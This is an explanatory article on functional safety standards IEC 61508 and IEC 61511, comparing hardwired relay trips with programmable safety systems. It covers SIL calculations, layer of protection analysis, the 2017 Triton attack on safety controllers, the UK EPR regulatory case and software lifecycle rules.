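# Hardwired trips and programmable safety functions in process safety standards, and what they imply for AI components

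## How process plants control danger and measure protection

Process plants, such as oil refineries, chemical works and paper mills, move material through vessels, pipes and reactors. Much of this material is flammable, toxic or under high pressure. Ordinary control equipment keeps pressures, temperatures and levels within their normal range. When it fails to do so, a separate automatic action, called a trip, brings the process to a safe state, typically by closing a valve or stopping a pump.

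In a hardwired trip, wiring, relays or solid-state circuits connect the measurement to the valve, and no software runs. In a programmable trip, a computer connects them. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, dates the dispute between the two to the 1980s, when industrial programmable controllers arrived and many engineers questioned whether they were fit for safety work. Two international standards, IEC 61508 and IEC 61511, now accept both, and they require more care in design the more risk the trip has to remove. Much the same dispute has begun over AI components.

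### One vessel and its safeguards

Lundteigen's examples centre on a vessel that separates an explosive mixture into gas and liquid, which leave by separate pipes. If the control valve on the outlet closes when it should not, the mixture keeps flowing in, the pressure rises, and the vessel may burst and its contents explode.

A control loop normally keeps the pressure down. A transmitter measures the pressure, a controller compares the reading with the desired value, and the outlet valve opens or closes slightly in response. The loop is part of the basic process control system (BPCS), the equipment that keeps the plant in its normal operating range. The BPCS can also cause overpressure, since a faulty controller may shut the outlet valve.

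The trip has its own pressure sensor and a limit somewhat above the normal range. When the pressure passes that limit, a shutdown valve on the inlet closes completely. If that fails too, there is a mechanical relief valve, in which a spring holds a disc shut until the pressure overcomes it. Gas then escapes to a flare and burns. The relief valve needs no electricity and contains no logic.

The standards call the trip a safety instrumented function (SIF), meaning one specified protective action. The equipment that carries it out is a safety instrumented system (SIS), which consists of sensors, a logic solver that determines from their readings whether to trip, and final elements, such as the shutdown valve, that act on the process. One SIS often serves many SIFs. For example, the same logic solver might also close the inlet when the liquid level is too high. The definition does not require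 a computer. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2009), a reprint of the 2003 edition of IEC 61511-1 (since superseded), says in a note that an SIS "may or may not include software", and its examples of logic solvers include pneumatic and hydraulic ones.

The same text defines a protection layer as any independent mechanism that reduces risk by control, prevention or mitigation. The trip and the relief valve both qualify, and an emergency plan can too. Independence is the hardest requirement to meet. If the trip and the control loop shared a transmitter, a stuck reading could cause the overpressure and also keep the trip from detecting it.

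### The same trip in relays and in software

A relay is a switch that an electromagnet moves. Current through its coil pulls the contacts into one position, and when the current stops they return to rest. Lundteigen (2026), in *Hardware and Software Logic*, shows how to build a shutdown from such parts. In normal operation the pressure switch on the vessel stays closed, and current passes through it to the coil of a first relay. That relay holds a contact closed, and the contact feeds the coil of a second one, the trip relay. At the far end, power to a small solenoid valve keeps compressed air on the shutdown valve, and the air holds it open. High pressure undoes this arrangement in order:

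1. The pressure switch opens.
2. The first relay loses its current and its contact opens. Another contact on the same relay closes and raises an alarm.
3. The trip relay loses its current, which cuts the power to the solenoid valve.
4. The air escapes and the shutdown valve closes.

An electromagnetic relay typically responds in 5 to 15 milliseconds. A power cut or a broken wire has the same effect as high pressure. Engineers often prefer circuits that carry current during normal running because many simple faults then stop the plant and leave it safe. Other faults are dangerous, such as a contact welding shut or the valve sticking open after years without moving. Lundteigen's circuit also has a bypass button that keeps the trip relay energised whatever the pressure, so a person can disable the trip even when every component works.

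In the programmable version, a controller replaces most of the relays between the sensor and the solenoid. It reads the pressure from a transmitter, runs its program, sets its outputs, and repeats the cycle many times a second. One rule in the program switches the output off if the pressure is above the limit. This cuts power to the same solenoid valve, and the same shutdown valve closes. Programmers can write the rule as a ladder diagram, a graphical language that imitates a relay circuit with rungs of contacts and coils, so the two designs may look nearly alike on paper.

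A program can also do things that are difficult to do with wiring. Lundteigen's sample requirements for safety software include a two-out-of-three vote among pressure transmitters, a trip within 500 milliseconds, and a move to a safe state when a pressure signal is invalid. Plants usually run such programs on a safety PLC, a programmable controller designed and certified for safety functions, with redundant circuits and self-diagnosis.

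The choice between hardwired and programmable logic concerns the middle of the chain, between the sensors and the valves. The valves are much the same either way, but the sensors may differ. Many modern transmitters contain a microprocessor, so a trip with no software needs a plain switch as its sensor as well as hardwired logic.

### Demands, failure probabilities and safety integrity levels

The control loop works all the time, so people soon notice when it breaks, but the trip may sit idle for years. Each event that requires the trip to act is called a demand, and the standards classify a function that faces less than one demand a year on average as low-demand. Engineers measure a low-demand trip by the probability that it won't work when a demand occurs, and they measure functions that act more often or continuously by the number of dangerous failures per hour.

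That likelihood changes over time, because a hidden fault stays hidden until a demand or a test reveals it. Suppose that dangerous hidden faults arise in a simple trip at a constant rate λ, and that technicians test the trip fully at intervals of τ. Just after a test the probability that the trip is dead is close to zero. Just before the next test it is about λτ. The average over the interval, for small values of λτ, is

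PFDavg ≈ λτ / 2

where PFDavg stands for the average probability of failure on demand. A trip that develops one such fault in 50 years, with a test every year, has a PFDavg of about 0.02 × 1 / 2 = 0.01. Testing twice as often halves the figure. The number belongs to the whole function, so the designer adds up the contributions of sensor, logic solver and final element, and a superb logic solver cannot rescue a trip whose valve sticks.

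The risk reduction factor (RRF) is 1 / PFDavg. Lundteigen gives the example of a function with a PFDavg of 0.005 and one demand a year. The function may fail on no more than one demand in 200, so the hazardous event occurs once in 200 years instead of every year, and the RRF is 200.

IEC 61508 groups these values into four safety integrity levels (SILs), each covering a factor of ten. *Concepts and Requirements*, a set of lecture slides by Lundteigen and Rausand, gives typical uses for each level.

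| Level | PFDavg (low demand) | RRF | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 | 10 to 100 | Process shutdown |
| SIL 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 | 100 to 1,000 | Process shutdown |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 to 0.0001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | Last-in-line protection, such as isolating an oil well |
| SIL 4 | 0.0001 to 0.00001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | Railway signalling, usually in high-demand or continuous operation |

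In practice, SIL 3 is the highest level used for low-demand functions in process plants. Lundteigen reports that some industries rule out SIL 4 because they consider it unrealistic to build and run a function that performs that well. IEC 61511 does not apply to functions below SIL 1.

### Sharing out the risk reduction

How much protection the vessel needs depends on how often the pressure would get out of hand without it and how often the company can accept that outcome. Lundteigen works a case in which a tank would exceed its design pressure once in five years and the tolerable frequency is once in 10,000 years:

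RRF = (1/5) / (1/10,000) = 2,000

The trip could supply all of this alone. It would then need a PFDavg below 0.0005, which lies in the SIL 3 band. The alternative is to divide the work between a trip and some other kind of safety system, which on this vessel would be the relief valve. If the trip fails on at most one demand in 100 and the relief valve on at most one in 20, the frequency of overpressure with both failed is

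0.2 per year × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0001 per year

or once in 10,000 years. The trip's PFDavg of 0.01 falls exactly on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2, and Lundteigen takes the stricter level in such cases. The relief valve gets a failure probability but no SIL, since the functional safety standards do not cover the design of purely mechanical devices. The sum has no margin in it for poor data or gaps in knowledge.

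Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) is a standard procedure for doing this arithmetic. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, developed the method, and IEC (2016) includes it in an informative annex to part 3 of IEC 61511, alongside alternatives such as the risk graph. A team of specialists fills in a table with one row for each initiating event, such as a control valve that fails shut. In each row they enter the frequency of the event and the failure probability of each protection layer, using 1 for any layer that would not help against that event. They multiply the numbers in each row, add the results for rows that lead to the same accident, and compare the total with the target. The BPCS can be one of the layers, but its entry may not be lower than 0.1, and it must be 1 if the BPCS caused the event.

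If the existing layers don't reduce the risk enough, the shortfall determines how much risk reduction a new trip must provide. In Lundteigen's example, the existing layers leave a frequency of one overpressure accident every 833 years, while the target is one every 10,000 years. The team adds another SIF, which opens valves to the flare. Its PFDavg of 0.05 reduces the frequency to one accident every 16,667 years, so a SIL 1 function is enough.

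Multiplying these probabilities assumes that the layers fail independently. When they do not, the chance that both fail is greater than the product of their separate chances. Suppose that on one demand in 1,000 a shared cause, such as ice in the pipework, disables both the trip and the relief valve. This common-cause failure adds about 0.001 to the combined failure probability of 0.0005 in the table. The accident then happens about once in 3,300 years, three times as often as calculated, although neither device is much less reliable on its own.

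### Random and systematic failure

The λ in the formula above covers random hardware failures, which come from wear and chance. Springs corrode, electronic parts drift, and contacts pit. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will fail, but a large number of relays fail at a fairly predictable rate, which engineers can estimate from field data.

Systematic failures come from errors in specification, design, code, installation or maintenance, and they recur whenever the same conditions recur. If an engineer sets a trip at 60 bar on a vessel that bursts at 50, the trip will fail to protect the vessel every time the pressure reaches 50, however new its parts are. Replacing a component with an identical one doesn't correct the error; someone has to change the design or the procedure. The 2003 text from the Bureau of Indian Standards notes that a systematic failure can be induced by simulating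 its cause, which helps distinguish it from a random hardware failure.

Software has only systematic failures, because a program does not wear out. If it fails on a rare combination of readings, the fault has been present since someone wrote or last changed the code, and no earlier input exposed it. The processor and memory that run the program do wear out, but engineers count those breakdowns as hardware failures. Lundteigen and Rausand therefore follow IEC 61508 in defining software safety integrity by systematic failures alone. Hardwired trips avoid software faults, but a relay circuit would still fail if it were set to the wrong limit in the example above or had a wire on the wrong terminal.

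Duplicating equipment protects well against wear because two relays rarely fail at the same time. It does little against a coding error if both controllers run the same program, because inputs that trigger the error in one will also trigger it in the other.

The difference also limits what a PFDavg measures. According to the 2003 text, engineers cannot quantify systematic failures statistically, because they cannot easily predict the events that lead to them. A trip with a calculated PFDavg of 0.0005 may therefore fail more often than once in 2,000 demands if its program contains a fault, because a calculation from hardware failure rates does not include that fault. For this reason, a SIL sets both a band of probabilities and how strict the rules are for redundancy, software development, tools and working procedures. A SIL 3 function has to satisfy more of these rules than a SIL 1 function.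 A designer who claims a given level has to meet all the hardware, software and other systematic requirements for that level, and cannot offset a poor result on one with a good result on another.

### The two standards and their editions

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the generic standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry. Anyone who claims compliance must meet the first four of its seven parts. Manufacturers use it to develop and certify products, and committees use it as the basis for standards in particular sectors, including railways, cars and machinery. IEC 61511 is the version for process plants, used mainly by the companies that own, design and assemble them.

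Roughly speaking, the maker of the example vessel's safety PLC follows IEC 61508 for the hardware and for the embedded software that the plant cannot alter. The plant owner and its contractors follow IEC 61511 when they decide that the vessel needs a trip, assign it a SIL, choose the sensor and valve, write the trip program in a restricted language such as ladder diagrams, and test the trip over its working life. If they use a general-purpose language such as C, IEC 61511 directs them to the software part of IEC 61508. A relay-based trip falls under the same two standards because relays count as electrical technology.

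The second edition of IEC 61508 is in force. Its first part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), replaced a 1998 text. Voting on part 1 of the third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on 13 November 2026. Among other changes, the new part 1 clarifies the scope with regard to AI. It had not been published by early December. *Standards Development*, a page from the 61508 Association, a British group whose members help to revise these standards, puts publication in early 2027.

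The current requirements of IEC 61511 are in the 2016 edition of part 1, as amended in 2017. The commission's catalogue has listed "IEC 61511:2026 SER", IEC's *Functional safety* (2026), since February 2026. This is a bundle of existing documents and, despite its date, not a new edition. It contains part 1 with its amendment, parts 2 and 3 from 2016, and two technical reports from 2018 and 2020.

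## The case for keeping the final trip hardwired

Until the 1990s, engineers typically built safety logic from hardware alone, and some of it is still in use. Lundteigen cites the railway signalling at Oslo Central Station, which dates from the 1960s. Most new safety logic runs as software, but some engineers and at least one regulator hold that the last automatic barrier before an accident, or at least a backup to it, should contain no computer.

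The most outspoken advocates of hardwired trips sell the equipment. Rankin interviewed two of them for *When Less Is More* (2025). Tom Crumlish works for SOR Controls Group, which makes process instruments, and argues that "every layer of software introduces a new set of unknowns". Pete Fuller works for SIS-TECH, which developed a hardwired safety system called Diamond-SIS. He says "Hardware doesn't need a firewall" because it has no login, no remote access and no software to patch. The Processing Magazine version of the article, *When less is more* (2025), ends with SIS-TECH's name and web address, so its figures, such as a saving of up to 85% over a PLC, are best read as sales claims. Yokogawa, a Japanese automation company, makes a similar pitch for its own hardwired logic solver, ProSafe-SLS, which uses magnetic elements instead of a processor.

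Several reasons for keeping the final trip hardwired do not depend on vendors' claims. An engineer can list the ways a small relay circuit may fail and work out the effect of each failure. The circuit has no program for an intruder on the plant's network to rewrite. Relays are also unlikely to share a fault with the computers that control the plant.

### De-energise-to-trip

In the relay circuit on the example vessel, current must flow continuously to keep the shutdown valve open, an arrangement engineers call de-energise-to-trip. The designer chooses contacts that spring open when their coil loses current, so that the resting position of every part is safe.

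A power cut, a severed cable or a burnt-out coil therefore closes the valve, just as high pressure does. A burst air pipe also closes it, even if the electrical part still works. No device has to detect any of these faults. Yokogawa calls such a design inherently "fail-to-safe", meaning that it fails safe because of the circuit itself, not because of redundancy or diagnostics.

But each of these faults also stops a healthy plant, and for some equipment, stopping is itself dangerous. In Lundteigen's example, an emergency stop on a crane releases the load, which is harmless over empty ground but could kill someone standing below. For such equipment, designers may instead make the safety action depend on applying current. The function then needs a dependable power supply, often with a battery, and a broken wire can disable it without any outward sign.

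Programmable trips also use de-energise-to-trip. A safety PLC closes the valve by switching off an output, and a power cut switches off that output too. But a processor can stop mid-program while it still has power, and the output might then stay on. Makers of safety controllers therefore add output circuits that go to a safe state when the main processors fail. A relay circuit has no program that can freeze, so its designer has one fewer kind of fault to guard against.

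### Type A, Type B and low complexity

IEC 61508 gives this simplicity some formal credit. Analog Devices' *Unpacking IEC 61508*, a post by a chip manufacturer, explains the rules. An element is Type A if it meets three conditions:

- the failure modes of all its components are well defined;
- engineers can completely determine how it behaves when a fault occurs;
- dependable failure data support the failure rates that its maker claims.

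A device that doesn't meet all three conditions for Type A is Type B. A relay can meet them. A PLC is Type B because nobody can list every way a microprocessor may fail, let alone predict what its program would do in each case.

The type affects how much redundancy and fault detection a designer must provide. The standard measures fault detection by the safe failure fraction, which is the share of all failures that lead to the safe state or that diagnostics detect. If 60 of every 100 failures of a relay open its contact and stop the plant, and monitoring detects another 10, the fraction is 70%. A Type A element can serve at SIL 1, 2 or 3 with a safe failure fraction of zero if the designer adds enough redundancy. A Type B element needs a higher fraction, more redundancy or both.

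These requirements apply in addition to the PFDavg, even though a low enough PFDavg should suffice in theory. Analog Devices points out that predicted failure rates are notoriously unreliable and generally leave out systematic failures. Extra redundancy and diagnostics help guard against both problems, and less of this protection is needed when engineers know all the failure modes of an element.

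The related term "low complexity" applies to whole systems and requires only the first two conditions for Type A, so a simple circuit with poor failure data can have low complexity without being Type A. Omron's *What Is A Low Complexity E/E/PE Safety-Related System?* reproduces an example from the International Electrotechnical Commission in which one or more limit switches cut the power to an electric motor through contactors, which are heavy-duty relays. The relay trip on the vessel is similar, but it operates a valve instead of a motor.

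The IEC's draft third edition of IEC 61508 part 3, which covers software, excludes low-complexity systems from its scope, but this does little for a relay trip, which has no software. A more important relaxation lets the owner of a low-complexity system omit certain requirements elsewhere in the standard if dependable field experience gives the necessary confidence. The standard does not list those requirements, so the owner has to choose them and justify the choice. The IEC's guidance in Omron's *How Does IEC 61508 Apply To Low Complexity E/E/PE Safety-Related Systems?* calls the conditions "very restrictive".

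Analog Devices gives a sensible reason for the relaxation. Rules about the development process are largely meant to prevent errors that nobody would find afterwards, so the process probably matters less if engineers already know every failure mode and its effect. This supports hardwiring the trip when the circuit is small, but it is much less clear that a cabinet with several hundred relays would still qualify for the relaxation.

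### The Triton attack

Rankin illustrates the danger from hackers with the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel pipeline, but that attack did not involve a safety system. In a much better example from 2017, intruders put malicious software, later named Triton, on the safety controllers of a plant in the Middle East. Hart Energy reported that the British government placed the plant in Saudi Arabia and that earlier accounts had identified it as the Petro Rabigh refinery complex on the Red Sea.

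The controllers were Triconex safety PLCs from Schneider Electric, each with three processor modules running the same logic. The FBI's industry notice *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) describes how the intruders moved through the office and plant networks to the safety system. FireEye, a security company quoted in CRN's *Safety Concerns Emerge From Triton Malware Targeting Industrial Control Systems*, found that they had reached the engineering workstation, which engineers use to load programs into the controllers. From there they altered the controllers' firmware, the built-in software on which the trip program runs, while it was running in memory. According to the FBI, the added code gave them complete remote control of the SIS.

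The FBI attributes the attack to a Russian government research institute. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* alleges that the conspirators designed Triton to make the system behave unsafely while appearing to work normally. With the trip disabled this way, a dangerous rise in pressure could have continued unchecked, whether the intruders caused it or it happened by chance.

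Instead the plant shut down, in June 2017 and again in August. FireEye found that the controllers went to their safe state because the program code in their redundant processors failed a validation check. The FBI blames bugs in the malware for the anomaly. According to an article that InfoSec News circulated, the owners suspected a mechanical fault after the first shutdown and called in investigators only after the second.

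If relays had made the decision to trip, the intruders would have had no firmware to modify and no workstation from which to load new logic. They might still have used the BPCS to drive up the pressure, but the relays would then have closed the valve. Someone would have had to go to the cabinet and change the wiring or hold down a bypass to disable the trip. This protection lasts only as long as the logic can't be changed over a network. Yokogawa and SIS-TECH both offer connections that let their hardwired systems report to the plant's control computers, and these connections must only send information out.

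The same events also lend some support to safety PLCs, because the controllers' own checks stopped the plant. But those checks worked because the attackers had made a mistake, and a more careful version of Triton might have gone unnoticed until the plant needed the safety function. The FBI recommended isolated safety networks, one-way gateways for outgoing data, locked cabinets, and strict control of the physical key that puts a controller into programming mode. It did not advise a return to relays. These measures restore some of the physical barriers built into a relay trip, but they work only if staff follow them for decades.

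Researchers catalogue tens of thousands of new software flaws every year. That strengthens the security argument, but less than it may seem to, because attackers exploit only a small share of the flaws, safety controllers are a tiny part of the software counted, and an attacker must still reach a controller to use a flaw in it. The maker can also repair a reported flaw. Getting the repair into plants is harder, a problem that relay circuits avoid because they never need such updates. Schneider Electric released a corrected version of its controller in June 2018, and almost four years later the FBI warned that vulnerable older versions were still in use.

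### A non-computerised backup for the UK EPR

British nuclear regulators faced the same choice and favoured a hardwired backup. Two French companies, EDF and AREVA, had submitted a reactor design called the UK EPR for approval. In their original proposal, two computer systems could shut down the reactor. The main protection system ran on a platform called Teleperm XS, and the backup ran on Siemens' SPPA-T2000.

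The nuclear regulator, then part of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), set out its objections in a letter, *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture* (HSE, April 2009), and warned that the issue could prevent approval. Its inspectors judged the arrangement "overly complex". The same company had developed both platforms, and numerous links connected them. Less critical systems could send commands to the most critical one, whereas British practice normally allowed traffic only in the other direction. Even the operators' manual trip appeared to pass through a computer in the lowest of three safety classes.

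The inspectors also rejected the claimed failure rates. EDF and AREVA had assumed that the main system would fail on one demand in 100,000 and the backup on one in 10,000. Nuclear standards and guidance normally allowed no claim better than one in 10,000 for a computer system of the highest class, and the Siemens platform was not in that class. HSE thought both figures would be "very difficult if not impossible to substantiate". Multiplied together, the two figures implied both systems would fail on only one demand in a billion. The corresponding claim at Sizewell B, a British reactor with a computerised main system and a hardware-based second one, was one in 10 million for the most frequent faults.

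HSE asked EDF and AREVA to examine whether a hardware backup was reasonably practicable, noting that the designs of Sizewell B, Olkiluoto 3 in Finland, and the AP1000 already had one. The companies agreed to add a non-computerised safety system to protect the reactor if both computer platforms failed completely. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2013) records the new limits.

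| System | Failures per demand, original claim | Failures per demand, revised limit |
|---|---|---|
| Main protection system (Teleperm XS) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Computerised backup (SPPA-T2000) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Non-computerised safety system | not in the design | 1 in 1,000 |

The three revised figures also multiply to one in a billion, so on paper the hardware backup made the reactor no safer than originally claimed. It let the companies lower the software claims they could not support and make up the difference with another technology. The multiplication is valid only if the three systems fail independently, and the regulator required a separate justification of the combined figures.

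The doubts about the two computer platforms had some basis. When EDF and AREVA later compared Teleperm XS with a newer version of SPPA-T2000, they found hardware and software components common to both, and they committed to replacing firmware in one and a communications chip in the other. They had needed the newer version because the original was becoming obsolete before the reactor was built, which is another argument for simpler equipment with a long life.

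The regulator scrutinised the hardware too. Its chief assessor wrote of a control panel with ordinary push buttons, lamps and analogue displays that such systems can generally be rigorously shown to be safe "due to their simplicity", but still required evidence that this panel met the relevant standards. For the non-computerised system, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Design Information for Non-Computerised Safety System Required* lists analyses of failure modes and reliability, tests, quality assurance and maintenance plans. The regulator still allowed computers, and the largest share of the protection rests on the computer-based Teleperm XS. The case is therefore a precedent for a hardwired backup, not for a reactor whose trips are all hardwired.

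### Welded contacts, large circuits and smart transmitters

Engineers can know how a relay might fail without knowing that it has failed. For example, a surge of current can weld the relay's contacts together. The circuit then stays closed even when the coil loses its current, so de-energise-to-trip gives no protection. If the trip is not operated, the weld can stay hidden for years.

Designers commonly guard against welded contacts in two ways. They can put two relays in series, so that either can break the circuit if the other has welded. They can also use relays with force-guided contacts, which Lundteigen describes as standard in safety applications. In these relays, a mechanical link makes the sets of contacts move together. If one set has welded, the others cannot return to rest, and a monitoring circuit can detect that the relay has not switched. The circuit can detect this only when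 the relay is commanded to switch, so an idle trip still needs regular tests. Safety PLCs, by contrast, check themselves while they run, and exida, a company that certifies safety equipment, holds that such self-diagnosis can match or outperform redundancy alone.

Size is a bigger problem. If a trip acts when two out of three pressure switches open, the current must keep flowing as long as any two switches remain closed. A simple relay circuit does this with three parallel branches, one for each pair of switches, with two contacts in each branch, or six in all. A two-out-of-four vote needs four branches of three contacts, or twelve in all. A plant with dozens of such functions has a lot of wiring, which somebody has to check against the drawings after every change. Lundteigen lists this rapid growth and the labour of making changes as the main drawbacks of hardwired logic.

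Fuller replies that technicians can usually modify even a large hardwired system in a day, and that most such trips stay unchanged for decades. The second point is stronger. A single overpressure trip may well need no changes in 20 years, whereas a complex that keeps adding units will need many. Rankin also claims that removing software reduces human error. It does prevent accidental changes to code, but a technician can still put a wire on the wrong terminal. According to the article, however, PLCs suit applications with hundreds of sensors or complicated sequences.

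A plant can hardwire some trips and program others. Hazardex's *Solving the logic solver gap in SIS design* (2026) describes the traditional options as a full safety PLC or a separate trip unit for each loop. According to Lundteigen, cyberattacks are making people more aware of the need to combine hardware and software logic for the most critical functions. The example vessel could use a safety PLC for most of its trips and a small relay circuit for the overpressure that might burst it.

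A hardwired trip circuit may still depend on software in the devices connected to it. If a smart transmitter measures the pressure, its firmware determines the reading the relays receive, and a firmware fault can defeat the trip however simple the rest of the circuit is. Under IEC 61508, a plant must account for this because the Type A and Type B classifications apply to each element separately. exida's *IEC 61508 2010 Definitions Regarding Minimum Hardware Fault Tolerance* gives a sensor, a programmable controller and a final element as typical examples of elements, so relay logic does not make a Type B transmitter any easier to justify.

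The difficulty also arose with the UK EPR. The Office for Nuclear Regulation made EDF and AREVA define how they would justify smart devices in safety systems, and asked for evidence about any component that served more than one line of protection. If the same model of transmitter feeds both the computer and its hardwired backup, a single firmware error may leave both without a reliable reading.

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose internal circuits an engineer configures with design code. exida notes that certified logic solvers already use FPGAs and run no software in operation, which might help protect them from hackers. But the design code can contain errors, just as a program can. The Office for Nuclear Regulation would have allowed FPGAs, but not microprocessors, in the UK EPR's non-computerised system. It still treated FPGAs as programmable devices and expected additional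 evidence, including assessment by an independent third party.

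## The case for programmable safety systems built with graded rigour

In 1987, the British safety regulator HSE published guidelines on using computers in safety functions, which industry had already begun to do with mixed results. This was more than 20 years before HSE's inspectors pressed for a hardware backup on the UK EPR.

Engineers who accept software in trips argue that developers can keep dangerous errors rare by working more strictly on trips that have to remove more risk. They also point out that a computer can test its own hardware far more often than a technician can test a relay.

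### From the 1987 guidelines to IEC 61508

After the Second World War, safety functions ran on simple pneumatic, hydraulic or relay circuits, and engineers could predict how a fault would affect them. According to *Functional Safety: the next edition of IEC 61511* (Generowicz, 2016), electronic and programmable systems joined them in the 1970s. Lundteigen lists the objections that followed in the 1980s. Relay logic was familiar and easy to check, while a software fault could stay hidden until unusual conditions triggered it. Programs were easy to change, and any change might introduce a new fault. Software engineering also had no accepted practice for safety-critical work.

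Early experience confirmed some of this. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Electrical, Electronic and Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Control Systems* (dated 2011 but written in the 1990s) describes poor planning, inadequate safety requirements, weak procedures for validating software, and documents that did not match the equipment in the plant. Most of these are management failings, so rules about how to do the work were a natural remedy.

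HSE's 1987 guidelines were an early set of such rules. A German draft standard followed in 1990, and in 1996 the Instrument Society of America issued ISA S84, a standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries. Meanwhile the IEC was drafting IEC 61508, and Brazendale (1995), of HSE, explained to process engineers how the draft dealt with random, common-cause and systematic faults. The IEC released the standard's software part, IEC 61508-3, in December 1998. The first edition of IEC 61511 came in 2003, and Generowicz calls it virtually identical to ISA S84.

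Acceptance of programmable safety systems took longer. Process Engineering's *Safety standards* (2002) reported that IEC 61508 had replaced HSE's own document as the basis for British guidance that year. Control Design's *Learn to Trust Safety PLCs* (2003) noted that regulators in some places still did not allow software in critical protection.

According to an overview by IEC (2022), one aim of IEC 61508 is to "release the potential" of the technology. For trips, that potential includes finding faults early, recording how quickly a valve closes, and protecting plants too large or too remote for relay logic to be practical.

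### Why the standards regulate methods

A failure rate is enough to describe random hardware failures, but a note in the 2016 edition of IEC 61511-1 explains that describing a systematic failure takes both the probability that the fault exists and the rate at which the conditions that trigger it arise. Suppose the program on the example vessel mishandles a high pressure when two transmitters send invalid readings at once. To predict the failure rate, an engineer would have to know how likely the program is to contain this error and how often that combination occurs. Engineers can rarely get either number from field experience, so, according to the note, a qualitative approach is preferable.

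Testing cannot fill the gap by itself. If three transmitters each send a 12-bit reading, which can take 4,096 values, there are about 69 billion combinations. At ten tests a second, trying them all would take more than 200 years, even without testing for faults that depend on the order in which readings arrive. The ILO Encyclopaedia reports that the standards' writers based assurance on rules for designing, implementing and maintaining the software, because nobody had a widely accepted way to quantify software failure. Whether such rules can justify a numerical failure probability is a separate dispute.

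The rules cover much more than code. HSE studied 34 incidents involving control systems in chemical plants and machinery and traced each to the stage of work where its primary cause arose. IEC gives the breakdown:

| Stage | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Specification | 44% |
| Design and implementation | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% |

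The percentages are rough because the study covered so few incidents, and 15% is only about five cases. The study also covered control systems in general, so it does not show whether programmable trips are better or worse than hardwired ones. Still, it suggests that a standard confined to programming would miss most of the causes, which supports the decision to regulate the whole life of the system.

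### The V-shaped lifecycle

IEC 61508-3 divides software development into phases, which engineers usually draw as a V. Specification and design run down the left arm, coding is at the bottom, and testing runs up the right arm. For the example vessel, the work would go roughly as follows:

1. The software safety requirements define what the program must do and at which SIL. One requirement might be to close the inlet valve within 500 milliseconds when two of three transmitters read above the limit.
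2. The architecture assigns the work to the main parts of the system, such as the input module, the voting logic and the output module.
3. The system and module designs settle the details, down to the card and channel that receive each transmitter's signal.
4. Programmers write the code, and reviewers check it against the module design before anyone runs it.
5. Testers run each module separately, then the modules together, and then the complete program on its actual hardware.
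6. In validation, the team checks the finished software against the safety requirements from step 1.

The V shape pairs each design phase with a test phase. In the first edition (IEC final draft, December 1997), designers write a module's test specification along with its design, so the tests exist before the code and reflect what the module should do. Planners also decide before validation which input signals to apply, in what order, and what outputs to expect.

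Each phase also ends with verification, in which someone checks its output against the documents that went into it. If a later phase exposes a mistake in an earlier one, the team has to return to the earlier phase and repeat the ones after it. Small projects may merge phases, and developers may use another lifecycle if it meets all the same objectives.

The scheme is better at catching differences between two documents, or between a document and the code, than at catching errors in the first document. A program that correctly applies a wrong pressure limit will pass every test. Lundteigen therefore recommends some early validation to judge whether the specification suits its purpose. HSE traced a large share of incidents to specification, so this early check probably deserves as much effort as the tests at the end.

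### What the technique tables require

For each phase, IEC 61508-3 has a table that grades each technique at every SIL. The grades are HR (highly recommended), R (recommended), a dash (no recommendation for or against) and NR (not recommended). The rows below come from the 1997 final draft of the first edition.

| Phase | Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Semi-formal methods | R | R | HR | HR |
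| Specification | Formal methods | – | R | R | HR |
| Architecture | Dynamic reconfiguration | – | NR | NR | NR |
| Choice of language | Language subset | – | – | HR | HR |
| Detailed design | Structured programming | HR | HR | HR | HR |
| Detailed design | Defensive programming | – | R | HR | HR |
| Module testing | Dynamic analysis and testing | R | HR | HR | HR |
| Modification | Revalidation of the complete system | – | R | HR | HR |

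Semi-formal methods use diagrams and tables with defined meanings, while formal methods use mathematical notation that allows proofs. A language subset leaves out error-prone features of a programming language. In defensive programming, the code checks for implausible values, such as a negative absolute pressure. In dynamic reconfiguration, the software rearranges its own tasks while running, for instance after a processor fails.

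In this selection, one technique is highly recommended at SIL 1, two at SIL 2, six at SIL 3 and seven at SIL 4. For specification, the current edition still highly recommends semi-formal methods at SIL 3 and above and formal methods at SIL 4, according to The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), a guide for software assessors.

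A developer who uses a technique marked NR, or leaves out one marked HR, should explain the reasons in writing during safety planning and agree them with the assessor. The developer may skip a technique marked R without giving reasons. Some techniques are alternatives, and the developer needs only one of them. In the 1997 draft, the two specification methods are alternatives, so semi-formal methods alone can satisfy that part of the table even at SIL 4.

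In practice, NR can still be a serious obstacle. Dynamic reconfiguration and artificial intelligence for fault correction have the same grades, and anyone who wanted to use either in a SIL 2 trip would have to persuade an assessor that the benefits justify going against the standard's advice. That is difficult for a technique with little record in safety work.

Two teams can both claim to have tested a module when one tested it far more thoroughly than the other. An informative annex to the current edition therefore describes three levels of rigour with which a technique can be applied, and The 61508 Association reproduces them. The lowest level has few or no objective acceptance criteria. For example, an experienced tester might pick the test cases by judgement. The middle level has objective criteria, such as a measure of how much of the code the tests have exercised. The highest level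 requires systematic reasoning that the software has the desired property, such as a formal proof. The annex suggests the lowest level for SIL 1 and SIL 2, the middle level for SIL 3 where it is available, and the highest available level for SIL 4.

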